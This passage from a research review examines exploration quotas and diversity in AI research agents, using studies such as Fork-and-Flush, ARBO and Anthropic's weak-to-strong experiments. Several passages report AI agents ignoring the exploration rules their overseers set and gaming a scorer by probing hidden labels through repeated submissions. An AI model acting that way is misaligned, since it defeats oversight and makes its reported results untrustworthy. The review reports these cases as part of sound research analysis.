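A quota that is too small to overturn the prior gives up successes elsewhere without changing the allocator's later choices. In the example, the ten projects in B make up for those lost successes because B is better. But an allocator with many neglected directions will lose successes on most of them if its low estimates are mostly right, and it needs an occasional switch to make up the loss. Spreading the quota thinly makes a switch less likely. If ten reserved projects are split evenly among ten directions that each have a Beta(4,36) prior, one success raises a direction's estimated success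 rate to only 12%.

### Tests of forced exploration

*Bilevel Autoresearch* (Qu and Lu, 2026) describes a model whose prior kept it away from a better option. The model had 30 five-minute training runs to improve the training of a small language model. It first tried a larger batch size (the amount of data processed before each update), which made things worse. It then found two small improvements and kept proposing them, with up to 22 rejections in a row. A smaller batch size would have helped much more by fitting more updates into the five minutes, but the plain loop never tried it in any of its three searches.

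In another version, the software reviewed the log every five runs and froze settings that seemed to have stalled. It froze the batch size after the failed increase, so the model could no longer make the better choice of reducing it.

Qu and Lu then had the same model write new search rules for the loop. One banned returning to recently tried settings, and another forced the model to vary settings it had been ignoring. With rules like these, two of three searches found the smaller batch size, and the average improvement was five times that of the plain loop. But two of three searches in another group also found it, even though the new rules had not been successfully applied. With so few searches, the forced exploration may not have caused the gain.

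The minimum share in *LLMZero* made no difference in its four main tests, where the best results all developed from the original starting settings, which were already good. Fang and colleagues then tried a deliberately bad starting point, with a penalty that stops the model from changing much set to ten times its usual strength. The best result came from a forced fresh start and scored 56.1% on a music-theory test, compared with 51.5% for the best result developed from the bad settings.

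The paper describes the rule as "robustness insurance", which seems fair, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. Both scores appear to come from one search, so the original line had fewer runs than it would have had without the rule. The rule's effect on training time is also unclear, because the paper attributes some of the system's extra training time to forced fresh starts but elsewhere reports that the rule was never triggered in the main tests.

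Yang and colleagues compared their rotation with more complicated schedules by replaying a record of 473 past experiments from six settings. Schedules that adapted to results, or that let an agent choose the type of experiment, were not consistently more efficient than the fixed rotation. This suggests that a simple rule need not be much less efficient. But a replay only has results for experiments in the record, so it can't measure what a schedule would gain from exploring a direction that nobody tried.

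### Fork-and-Flush

The most thorough test of scheduled branching is *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026). The study began by comparing independent runs of the same agent on the same task. On one programming problem, eight runs leveled off at scores between 68 and 100, and much more compute did not close the gaps.

To see whether the runs were pursuing different ideas, Cai and colleagues had a language model describe the method used in each submitted program. The model then compared the descriptions three at a time, judging which were most alike. The researchers used these judgments to draw a map that placed similar methods close together. Submissions from the same run tended to stay in one region, which they call an "idea basin". The map correctly predicted 85% of the judgments not used to draw it, compared with 50% for guessing. On a scheduling task, however, the regions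 overlapped so much that the researchers drew no conclusions from them.

Their method forces the agent to branch at fixed points:

1. Four agents start from nothing, each with about 6% of the total budget. The one with the highest score continues alone.
2. When the run has used 33% of the budget, it splits into four branches. Each gets a copy of the files but not the conversation that led to them, and again about 6% of the budget.
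3. The highest-scoring branch continues alone, and the other three stop.
4. The same thing happens at 66% of the budget.

This commits much more of the budget than a 10% quota does. Twelve branches at 6% each use about 72% of the budget, and the nine that lose account for 54%.

Cai and colleagues compared the method with one long run and with "best of four", which divides the budget among four independent runs and keeps the best result. All three had the same compute budget on each of 13 tasks. The table gives the averages for five of the tasks, followed by the overall average.

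| Task | Single run | Best of four | Fork-and-Flush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest problem (AHC014) | 23.7 | 20.7 | 57.5 |
| Finding the cheapest ordering of 1,000 items | 24.6 | 26.2 | 49.5 |
| Packing shapes into a rectangle | 88.6 | 90.7 | 94.4 |
| Placing relay stations | 72.6 | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| Code-breaking | 155.3 | 141.1 | 144.6 |
| All 13 tasks, rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

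Fork-and-Flush had the highest average on every task except code-breaking, where the single run scored higher. The overall figures make the advantage look more uniform than it is, because each task's scores are rescaled to the same range, so a gain of 0.2 points on the relay stations can count as much as a doubling on another task. The method was tested only five times per task (four on one), but the gains on the contest problem and the ordering task are too large to dismiss.

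Branching explains only part of the improvement. On 11 of the tasks, the rescaled average was 0.45 for a single run, 0.57 with branching alone and 0.55 when the agent only cleared its conversation at the scheduled points. Doing both gave 0.71. The result for clearing alone fits Akke and colleagues' finding that models explored more when the prompt no longer included the list of past experiments.

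Branching at fixed points in the budget also proved more dependable than waiting for progress to stall. In early trials, Cai and colleagues had the agent branch only when its score stopped improving, but 15 of 25 runs used up their budget before that happened because tiny improvements kept postponing it. An agent stuck on minor tuning can produce such improvements for a long time. A strategy that Yu and colleagues describe in *FML-bench* could have the same weakness, because it starts with greedy search and switches to several branches only after progress stalls.

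### Why early selection favors quick payoffs

Each new branch gets about 6% of the budget to show enough progress to continue. A branch that makes small improvements to working code can raise its score almost immediately, while one that tries a different approach may first have to rebuild everything that already worked. The loop would therefore drop a new approach that needs 10% of the budget to overtake the old one.

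Directions A and B show how strong this effect can be. If a loop gives each direction six projects and keeps the direction with more successes, B wins 67% of the time, A wins 15%, and they tie otherwise. If B's projects are slower, so that only three of its six have produced results when the loop has to choose, B wins 29% of the time and A wins 43%, even though B's success rate hasn't changed.

Fork-and-Flush can still adopt a new idea if it works quickly. In one run on the packing task, three of the four branches stayed close to their starting point, but the fourth switched to a clearly different method with its first submission. That branch had the highest score at the end of the round, and the run finished at 93.9, well above the typical single run.

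Cai and colleagues also told two of the four branches in each round to choose a fundamentally different approach, even if results got worse at first. Over 178 rounds, one of these branches won 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The agents may have ignored the instruction, or they may have followed it and found good ideas about as often as bad ones. Some may also have found ideas that needed more than 6% of the budget. The win rate is consistent with all of these explanations.

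More careful scoring during selection would not solve this. *PAC-CF* (2026), which studies searches where a language model scores the options, finds that repeated scoring reduces random variation but can leave consistent ranking errors in place. If the search drops a branch because of such an error, it cannot correct the mistake later. A quota meant to protect slow directions would have to protect them for longer, or at least keep the rejected branches so the loop could return to them.

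### A schedule set from outside

An outside rule can also decide when an agent explores, without using any information about the agent's ideas. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) presents ARBO, an agent that writes reward functions, the code that scores a robot or other controller as it learns. Testing one reward function means training a controller with it, which took an average of 9 minutes to over two hours, depending on the task. Most searches had a budget of 128 tests.

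The agent can read the full record of past tests and decides what to try next, but a separate schedule determines whether it explores or exploits. In exploit mode, it refines the best reward function so far. In explore mode, it has to start again from the original code with "a different method rather than different constants". The agent explores for the first five rounds, then exploits until 20 rounds in a row have brought no improvement. It then explores again until something beats the current best, for at most five rounds.

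The schedule sets when to explore based only on its own past instructions and the record of which rounds improved the best score, so the agent's low opinion of some kind of reward function can't stop the schedule from calling for exploration. Li and colleagues didn't let the agent choose when to explore because agents may concentrate too much on their current best, and because the agent's notes contain no reliable measure of uncertainty. However, the agent still decides what to try in explore mode, so its bias could return there.

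One test of ARBO's schedule made the agent always exploit, and another made it always explore. On a traffic-signal task, where feedback arrives at every step, neither change mattered. On a power-grid task, where useful feedback is rare, an agent that always exploited lost most of the full system's gain, as did an ordinary coding agent without any of ARBO's framework.

This is decent evidence that some exploration was necessary on the harder task, but weaker evidence that the schedule has to come from outside the agent. Nobody tested an otherwise identical agent that chose its own mode, and the ordinary coding agent also lacked other parts of the system.

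It is also uncertain how often the schedule returned to exploration. The agent can test several reward functions per round. If it tested four each time, 128 tests would last 32 rounds, and exploration could not resume before round 26. Even a small improvement before then would restart the 20-round count, much as small gains kept delaying the plateau trigger in the early trials of Fork-and-Flush. Only the first five rounds are guaranteed to go to exploration, and they come before the agent has a favorite to get stuck on.

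## Why can a quota fail when the same model decides how to fill it?

A quota can fail because it reserves a share of projects for exploration without specifying what those projects are. If the model that underrates direction B also writes the proposals, picks among them and judges the results, its low opinion of B can affect every step. Even if B got almost none of the exploration money, 10% of the budget would still be logged as exploration. ARBO is open to this problem because its agent decides what to try in explore mode.

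### Three filters

Suppose a rule reserves every tenth project slot for one the allocator rates unlikely to succeed. The proposer writes a batch of candidates for each reserved slot, but most are variations on A, because the model produces those most readily. The selector then picks the most promising of the "unlikely" candidates, which is usually the one that best fits its existing beliefs. If a project in B is selected anyway and succeeds, the evaluator may attribute the success to luck or a bug.

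The exploration that can change the allocator's mind is therefore a product:

effective exploration = quota × share of proposals outside the prior × relative chance of selection × share of successes recognized.

A proposal is outside the prior if it belongs to a direction the model would not otherwise fund. The relative chance of selection is how often the selector picks such proposals compared with a random draw, so 20% means a fifth as often.

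Nobody has measured all of these rates for a real system, so the following values are only an illustration:

10% × 5% × 20% × 50% = 0.05%, or one project in 2,000.

The quota reserves 1,000 of 10,000 projects. A random draw from the proposals would give 50 of the reserved places to neglected directions, but the selector gives them only 10. The evaluator recognizes half of their successes, so those 10 projects count for about 5.

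A larger quota would not help much. Even if it took the whole budget, only one project in 200 would be effective exploration, because the three filters together would remove the rest.

If B is the only neglected direction, it gets one project in 1,000, about as rarely as under Thompson sampling with the confident Beta(4,36) prior. B needs about 41 trials to overcome that prior, which would take about 41,000 projects at this rate, instead of 410 at one project in ten.

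Errors in judging do more harm than the formula implies. If the evaluator recognizes all of A's successes but only half of B's, B's true rate of 50% is measured as 25%, which is below A's 30%. More trials then make the allocator more confident in the wrong choice. B can permanently overtake A only if the evaluator recognizes more than 60% of B's successes. If it recognizes 80%, B's measured rate is 40%, and overcoming the confident prior takes more than 80 trials instead of 40.

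Weak proposals have the same effect, because they lower the success rate observed in the trials. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared over 90,000 AI proposals, written from the literature available in 2025, with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The agents matched research communities in broad directions but fell far behind in concrete approaches. Proposals scored higher when they agreed with what researchers went on to do, so a good idea that everyone was neglecting would also score poorly. Still, the result suggests that an agent could name direction B and then design poor projects for it.

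### An agent told to be bold

Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week run at University College Dublin, which used roughly 2,400 GPU-hours, produced an unusually detailed record of how an agent responds to such rules. The agent was improving an image-recognition network built on "channel attention", which compares the network's internal feature maps with one another instead of comparing parts of the image. They chose this design partly because it was unfamiliar. A language model has read far more about the usual kind of attention, so some of the agent's intuitions about channel attention were likely to be wrong.

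The agent's first accepted change produced about four-fifths of its total gain on the initial benchmark. Progress later slowed sharply, and 29 hypotheses in a row yielded six small improvements, but the agent kept proposing the same kind of change. It also never proposed several directions listed in its written brief, including training the network to imitate a larger one.

For the last phase, the researchers rewrote the brief to require bold structural hypotheses and a check of each one's novelty in the log. This was close to a quota of 100%, with the agent deciding what counted as bold. The brief also listed five example directions and told the agent to look beyond them. The agent tried a version of all five within its first eight hypotheses. Two of them, sparse attention and linear attention, were among the directions it had never proposed on its own.

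Only two of the 18 hypotheses in this phase beat the best design so far. The better one simplified the attention step with a published method called Linformer, bringing accuracy to 77.91% from a starting point of 77.65%. The next five hypotheses were variations on that change, and all five failed. During this stretch the agent repeatedly wrote that it had run out of room for improvement. It called for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another small change to the same component. The sixth used a different kind of operation but scored half a point below the best design, and the researchers ended the run.

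Every hypothesis in this phase changed the network's code and not just a setting, so the phase would have fully met a quota based on structural changes. The five variations on Linformer would have counted as much as any other hypothesis.

Whenever a clearly bold hypothesis failed, the agent also made several cautious proposals in a row, even when its instructions allowed another bold one. It proposed bold hypotheses again only when someone prompted it. The keep-or-revert rule made such failures likely because it compared the first attempt at a new idea with a design that the agent had refined over dozens of experiments. In the last phase, 13 of the 15 rejected hypotheses in the published log scored within 0.4 points of the best design. The loop normally ran each hypothesis only once, so some of these rejections may have been due to chance.

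Safdar and Saadeldin tried to separate the biases that came from their workflow from those that came from the model:

| Behavior | Due to the workflow | Due to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always building on the current best design | Mostly | Slightly |
| Never developing two designs in parallel | Mostly | Not at all |
| Adjusting settings when structural changes were also allowed | Partly | Partly |
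| Retreating after a bold failure | Not at all | Mostly |
| Relying on familiar papers | Not at all | Mostly |

They blame the workflow for most of the agent's caution, because any agent that must keep improvements and revert everything else will look greedy. Their best evidence comes from early in the run, when they gave the agent access to the research literature and permission to edit code. The share of hypotheses that changed code then rose from 5% to 76%, although the model was the same. But they also told the agent to look for novel mechanisms at that point, so it is unclear which change mattered. They judged how much to blame the workflow by reading the log, since they did not run the same model under a different workflow. The agent's retreats may also have been partly reasonable, because most of the bold hypotheses failed.

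Safdar and Saadeldin suggest compulsory "moonshots", in which every k-th hypothesis would have to introduce a mechanism that the agent had not tried, "irrespective of the agent's estimated probability of success". They have not tested this rule. It would prevent the agent from giving up on exploration after a failure. But if the agent also chose the mechanism, it could take an idea from the menu or rename a variation on its favorite, as it did in the last phase.

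This evidence comes from a single run of one agent on one problem, with no human researcher doing the same task for comparison. Another run might have gone differently. The run also does not show that the agent missed anything better, since nobody pursued the directions it ignored.

### An exploration minimum that a subagent could waive

A minimum exploration period is only as strict as the rule for ending it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one question per agent. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper, which one of the original paper's authors then reviewed. Because agents in pilot runs had settled on an approach too early, the researchers barred the agents from starting to write during the first 48 hours. However,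 a subagent, a helper working under the main agent, could lift the ban by rating the exploration as sufficient.

Both agents still stopped exploring early. One was studying how to control the personas of language models and had planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods. It stopped after five hours, when the first method showed some positive results, and ignored the other two. The other was looking for a way to detect when the data given to a model had changed in character. It rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before its deadline, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The reviewers rejected both papers.

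It is unclear how much the waiver mattered, because Kirgis and colleagues also report that the agents acknowledged the rules on exploration time and later ignored them. In either case, the agents that the rules were meant to restrain still decided when to stop. The minimum share in *LLMZero* was harder to evade because the software enforced it.

More hours would not have been enough if the agents spent them on weak tests. They began with their most ambitious hypotheses and rejected them on small or artificial datasets, so they discarded their best ideas first. Suppose six approaches all work, but a quick test has only a 30% chance of showing it. An agent that tests each approach once will reject any particular one 70% of the time and all six about 12% of the time.

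Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in its own standard software and saw many of the same failures. This agent found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial ones. The study covered only two research questions, too few to show how common early commitment is, and stronger models have come out since.

### Can models tell good unlikely ideas from bad ones?

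The selector and the evaluator would do less harm if they could recognize a good idea in an unfamiliar direction. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a survey of 6,749 scientists. Twenty-six language models proposed hypotheses for puzzles taken from recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. The preprints' authors rated each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue it. Removing careless answers left 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 people.

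Three AI judges rated the hypotheses on the same scales, and none of their ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. The judges scored nearly everything a little above the middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. Telling the judges to use extreme scores barely widened their range. The judges also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the human authors' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave the AI-written hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.36 for the human ones.

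A judge like this might well approve B, since it approves almost everything. But a quota has few slots, so the selector has to rank the candidates. If their scores are nearly equal, the ranking depends on small differences that have little to do with what experts think. A preference for AI-written ideas also makes a person's proposal less likely to be selected.

The survey is more encouraging about the proposer. Models that reason before answering produced hypotheses as varied as those of human authors, so the 5% in the illustration may be too pessimistic for them. But human authors predicted that an expected effect is absent in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where human authors made such a prediction, no model did. If direction B were to check whether a popular effect exists at all, proposers like these would seldom suggest it.

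*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models choose between research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety projects, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements, then scored them again. The final test contains 92 pairs in which the researchers were confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

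The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so most models' scores are hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite ranking among the best models on general tests of agents, so being strong at other work does not seem to make a model better at this task.

*TASTE* measures agreement between people, not whether the projects they pick succeed. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so even experts had little shared ability to rank these proposals. Models did better when the two proposals answered different research questions, and Fable 5 reached 69% on those pairs. Choosing between research directions is more like comparing those pairs, although the sample is small.

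Models are much better at planning experiments once someone else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks, with a separate agent writing all the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's results with less than half as much compute spent on experiments, though the uncertainty is wide. *TasteVal* did not test how well models choose problems. Together with the *TASTE* results, it suggests that an agent may be well suited to running direction B's projects even if it is poorly suited to deciding whether B gets any.

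### Changing who fills the quota

Each remedy weakens a different filter. The table applies them to the illustrative case, again with made-up values.

| Change | Effective exploration |
|---|---|
| None | 1 project in 2,000 |
| Double the quota to 20% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Separate evaluator that recognizes 90% of successes | 1 in 1,100 |
| Random draw instead of the selector's choice | 1 in 400 |
| Outside proposers, so that half of the proposals are outside the prior | 1 in 200 |
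| Outside proposers, random draw and separate evaluator | 1 in 22 |

B cannot stay ahead without the separate evaluator, even though it looks like the least useful change. With the original evaluator, B's measured success rate would stay at 25% no matter how many projects it got.

An allocator can discard unsound proposals and choose among the rest by lottery, as some funders do with grant applications. If models are barely better than chance at ranking competent proposals, choosing at random loses little. The allocator must screen proposals by whether the experiment can be done and could detect an effect. If it screened them by predicted chance of success, its prior would again affect which proposals were eligible. With a 15% minimum, for example, an allocator with the Beta(4,36) prior would discard every project in B. A lottery is also limited to proposals that have already been written.

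People or another model can suggest the directions instead, although models trained on similar text may have similar blind spots. The menu in Dublin shows that an agent will follow such suggestions, but it is less certain that they improve results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Anthropic had AI agents develop ways to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in models. Starting the agents from human researchers' ideas did not improve their results. Those problems had clear measures of success, though, and the agents' best methods already beat the humans'. The study did not test whether outsiders can help an agent that is neglecting a better direction, so it is only weak evidence against relying on outside suggestions.

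Literature retrieval could bring new directions into the pool by showing the proposer papers it would not have thought of. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* reports mixed results from 45,000 machine learning ideas. When a model wrote several ideas from the same eight papers, they were 5.6 to 17.9% less diverse than ideas written without any papers. Pooling ideas from different sets of papers increased diversity by 10.2 to 18.1% for four of the five retrieval methods. Average quality and novelty changed little.

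In 79.3% of the ideas, one or two of the eight papers had the most influence on every part, so changing the papers often seems better than requesting more ideas from the same ones. Sets of papers that differed more in content also tended to produce more varied ideas. But retrieval may be becoming less useful for increasing diversity. It increased diversity on average with 2025 models but slightly reduced it with their 2026 successors, mainly because the newer models produced more varied ideas without any papers.

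How the papers are chosen also matters. The Dublin agent could search the literature freely, but kept returning to a small group of familiar, well-cited papers. A fixed rule that supplied papers from neglected directions would avoid this.

Bao and colleagues trained a separate small model on the scientists' ratings to pick the better of two hypotheses. In biology, its picks matched the scientists' ratings 69% of the time on novelty and 67% on probability of being true, while the best existing models of this type were close to chance. This clearly improves on a general-purpose judge, but it replaces the model's prior with the scientists' own. The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their work, and they gave probability more than twice as much weight as novelty, so an evaluator trained on their willingness to pursue ideas could also neglect B. It is safer to judge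 a finished project by a measurement that everyone agreed on before it started.

The allocator must also have to accept the verdict. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers working for the agents never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and they raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers, and they gave too much weight to an outside review tool that was more lenient. (Both papers were poor, so the study can't show whether the stricter reviewers would have recognized a good one.)

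Under a rule against early cancellation, each reserved project runs until it reaches a sample size fixed in advance, whatever the agent thinks of the early results. This guards against the weak tests that eliminated the most ambitious hypotheses in those case studies, but it also wastes resources on projects that have plainly failed. One hypothesis in Dublin lowered accuracy by nearly 15 points, and repeating it unchanged would have taught the agent little. The rule could make an exception for failures that large. A crash is different because it may be unrelated to the idea's merit. The last Dublin hypothesis crashed immediately and ran normally after a one-line fix.

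### The case for filtering by the prior

Most unlikely ideas are bad, so it is often useful for a model to filter them out. Of the five menu directions in Dublin, only the simplified attention step clearly led to an improvement, and in *Heuresis* none of the more novel ideas came close to the best known recipes.

Dropping the filter can sacrifice successes without correcting the allocator's mistake. Suppose there are 40 neglected directions and the allocator assigns each a Beta(4,36) prior. The prior is accurate for 39 of them, which succeed 10% of the time, and wrong only for B. A 10% quota over 1,000 projects, spread evenly, gives each direction two or three trials. The agenda loses about 19 successes, and B gets far too few trials to overturn the allocator's low estimate of it.

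Concentrating the quota works better. The allocator could draw two of the 40 directions at random and give each 50 projects. B has a 5% chance of being drawn, and if it is, it would overtake A about two times in three. This sacrifices about as much as spreading the quota evenly, and on average the gains make up for the loss only if some 3,000 more projects follow. For a short agenda with many bad options, trusting the prior is the better choice.

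The prior can also be harmful when the model chooses between directions but useful when it chooses projects within one. An outside rule can assign the next 50 projects to B, while the model uses everything it knows to choose the best projects within B. This keeps the skill at planning experiments that Sherburn measured and removes only the model's power to exclude B. Someone outside the model must define the directions, though, or the model could describe a variation on A as a project in B.

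Random draws also let the allocator check its filter. If it runs 50 randomly chosen proposals that it rated at a 10% chance of success, about five should succeed. Fifteen successes would be strong evidence that its ratings are too low, since that many would occur by chance less than once in a thousand such tests. If the ratings are right, the check yields about ten fewer successes than putting the same projects in A. But it can only detect a general bias. If B is the one good direction among 40, the expected number of successes rises only from five to about five and a half, so the filter would still appear to work.

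## Does using several models or several starting points widen the search?

Using several models or starting points widens a search if they lead to different mistakes, but current models share many of their mistakes. A second model can recover a direction that the first one rejected only if it rates that direction higher. The most impressive benefit from varied starting points comes from a single comparison, and a similar later test did not reproduce it.

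### Shared and separate mistakes

Suppose each model has an 80% chance of underrating B so badly that it never tries B. If five models' ratings are independent, the chance that none of them tries B is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so there is a 67% chance that at least one does. If all five learned the same rating from the same papers, that chance is only 20%, the same as for one model.

| Number of models | Independent opinions | Half shared | Fully shared |
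|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| 20 | 99% | 59% | 20% |

The table gives the chance that at least one model tries B. In the "half shared" column, there is a 50% chance that all the models share one opinion and a 50% chance that each forms its own. Adding models can never raise the chance in that column above 60%.

The table also assumes that each model controls some of the budget. If five independent models voted on whether to fund B, a majority would support it only 6% of the time.

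### When sharing results does harm

Researchers who start with different opinions may not keep them for long if they all see the same results. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Kevin Zollman (2010) simulated groups of scientists who always use whichever of two methods looks better to them so far, and who learn from their own results and those of their contacts. Groups whose members had fewer contacts took longer to agree but more often settled on the better method. In a well-connected group, a few misleading results reach everyone and may lead them all to abandon the better method at the same time.

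Zollman's historical example is research into the cause of stomach ulcers. A 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. The idea was right for many ulcers, but it did not get serious attention again until the 1980s.

The same thing can happen with directions A and B. Suppose five greedy allocators slightly prefer B, with a Beta(1,2) prior (mean 33%), and each runs one project there. If they pool their results, they need two successes to stay with B, and there is a 19% chance that they get fewer and all leave. If each sees only its own result, the chance that all five leave is 3%. But on average half of them leave after a single unlucky failure, so 2.5 of the five still work on B, compared with about four when they pool their results.

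Strong initial beliefs can also keep an allocator from abandoning a good option. An allocator with a Beta(20,40) prior also estimates B's success rate at 33%, but it would stay with B through six failures in a row. Zollman found that either limited sharing or strong beliefs could preserve variety for long enough, but that both together could stop a group from ever agreeing. But strong beliefs help only if group members hold different ones, since nine copies of a model with the confident Beta(4,36) prior would all neglect B.

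*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied the settings of Zollman's model and found that limited sharing helped only on hard problems, where the group was small, each round produced little data and the two options were nearly equal. The paper concludes that reducing communication is poor general advice. In the example, if each allocator ran ten projects in B before deciding, the chance that a sharing group would abandon it would drop from 19% to about 0.1%. Limited sharing therefore makes more sense for an agenda with a few expensive projects than for a loop that runs hundreds of five-minute experiments.

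### Nine copies of one model

Anthropic published a direct test of varied starting points in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A small model labels training examples, with many mistakes, and the goal is to train a larger model well despite those mistakes. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

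(result with the small model's labels − small model's own result) / (result with correct labels − small model's own result).

A score of 0 means the larger model does no better than the small one, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if every label had been correct. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23.

Each agent in one team got a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings) or changing the weight given to different training examples. This team scored 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The other team got no such directions but still reached "almost triple" the human score, or a little under 0.69, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

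Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families, such as self-training, data filtering and changes to the loss function. They then calculated the entropy H, in bits, of the agents' choices at each point in the search. He and colleagues applied the same measure to code changes, but with natural logarithms instead of base-2 ones. With nine agents, H is 0 if they all work on the same family and 3.17 bits if each works on a different one. If seven work on self-training and the other two on separate families, H is about 1 bit, the same as for two equally popular families. Agents with directions stayed spread out, while those without them quickly crowded into a few families, and H collapsed.

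This suggests varied starting points can help a great deal, but there was only one team of each kind, so some of the difference could be luck. The scores may also be too high, because agents could submit answers as often as they liked, and some worked out hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected. On new kinds of data, the best method scored 0.94 for math and 0.47 for coding.

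Wen and colleagues then tried one of the methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, where it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. If they are right, nobody has tested the 0.97 method at that scale. This is a reason to doubt how useful the agents' discoveries are outside the original test, but it doesn't affect the finding that directions kept the search wide.

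### Starting from human researchers' ideas

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) seems to conflict with this. The study used agents to correct bad behavior in models, and compared 30 runs that started from an experienced researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Starting from the human researchers' ideas did not improve the results.

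The April experiment varied how widely a team spread out, while this one varied who chose the single idea that a team of five agents started from, so those results are compatible. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tested spread. They ran three kinds of team on the problem of making a model resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training). Some teams got no human idea, some shared one, and some got five different ideas, one per agent. With seven runs of each kind, the scores did not differ clearly, and the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

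The five ideas widened the search at first. Entropy over eight families of methods started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea. The difference disappeared after about 20 methods, and all three kinds of team ended near 0.4 bits, with almost every agent working on the same family.

So the difference between spread and a single direction does not fully explain why the studies disagree. Variety may help only if it lasts, as it did in April. Agents may also follow vague directions for longer than specific ideas, which they can try once and drop. While developing the April system, Wen and colleagues found that agents did much worse when given specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of those ideas were again about self-training, and others sounded good but didn't work. The August agents also started with a shared survey of the literature, which may have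 made human suggestions less useful. It is equally possible that the April team with directions was just lucky. The August test of spread is stronger in that it had seven runs of each kind, but it covered only one problem.

In the main August runs, agents often chose the method that dominated the literature. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. To push agents away from these defaults, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran two more searches that accepted only methods an AI judge found surprising. On sycophancy, the best surprising method closed 34% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23% in the ordinary run. The agents in the ordinary run may therefore have missed a better method, but the surprising method did worse than the ordinary one in a separate audit of the model's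 conversations. On another problem, power seeking, both kinds of run closed 41% of the gap.

### Running the same model again

The simplest way to get several starting points is to run one model several times, but this widens the search only as far as the model's random variation allows. Greedy allocators with the same prior and data all make the same choice. If each run has a 5% chance of choosing B, nine runs have a 37% chance of trying it at least once, and most of the other runs will probably duplicate one another. Assigning B to one run guarantees that B is tried.

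*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports a sharp drop in diversity when GPT-4o produced each product idea in a separate session. The likely reason is that a new session doesn't include the model's earlier ideas, so the model keeps producing its most probable ones. Giving the sessions different personas and constraints made the ideas significantly more varied. Having a person identify the problem and the AI solve it worked better than all but one of the strategies tested. People working without AI produced the most varied ideas.

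This seems to contradict Akke and colleagues' finding that models explored more when the prompt left out past experiments. The instructions may explain the difference. A list of earlier ideas is useful to a model told to avoid repeating them, but a model told to improve on the best result may imitate them.

Reruns can still help when early choices have lasting effects. In Cai and colleagues' study of one programming problem, independent runs tended to stay in different regions of the search space and reached very different scores. An allocator can check whether runs are diverging by comparing the first few projects of each before continuing with the rest.

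### Using different models

Using different models or agent frameworks adds a little variety. Tang and Yang, who found AI ideas less spread out than human papers, also measured the distance between ideas in the same research area. The average distance was 0.554 within a single framework, 0.570 between different models, 0.572 between different frameworks, and 0.599 between human papers. Changing the model or framework therefore closed a little over a third of the gap between a single framework and human papers.

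The earlier example assumed a distance of 0.5 between projects in the same direction and 0.7 between projects in different directions. On those assumptions, two ideas from different models would belong to different directions 35% of the time, compared with 27% for two ideas from one framework and about 50% for two human papers.

Models also tend to be wrong in the same way. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more alike for models with the same developer or architecture. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they differed in both. The models that an allocator would most want as second opinions may therefore be the least independent. (Test questions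 have known answers, so models might disagree more about the promise of a research direction.)

Models' answers to open-ended questions also overlap. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of automated research, suggests that such clustering may be a structural property of current models that adding more agents won't fix.

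### Letting agents discuss their ideas

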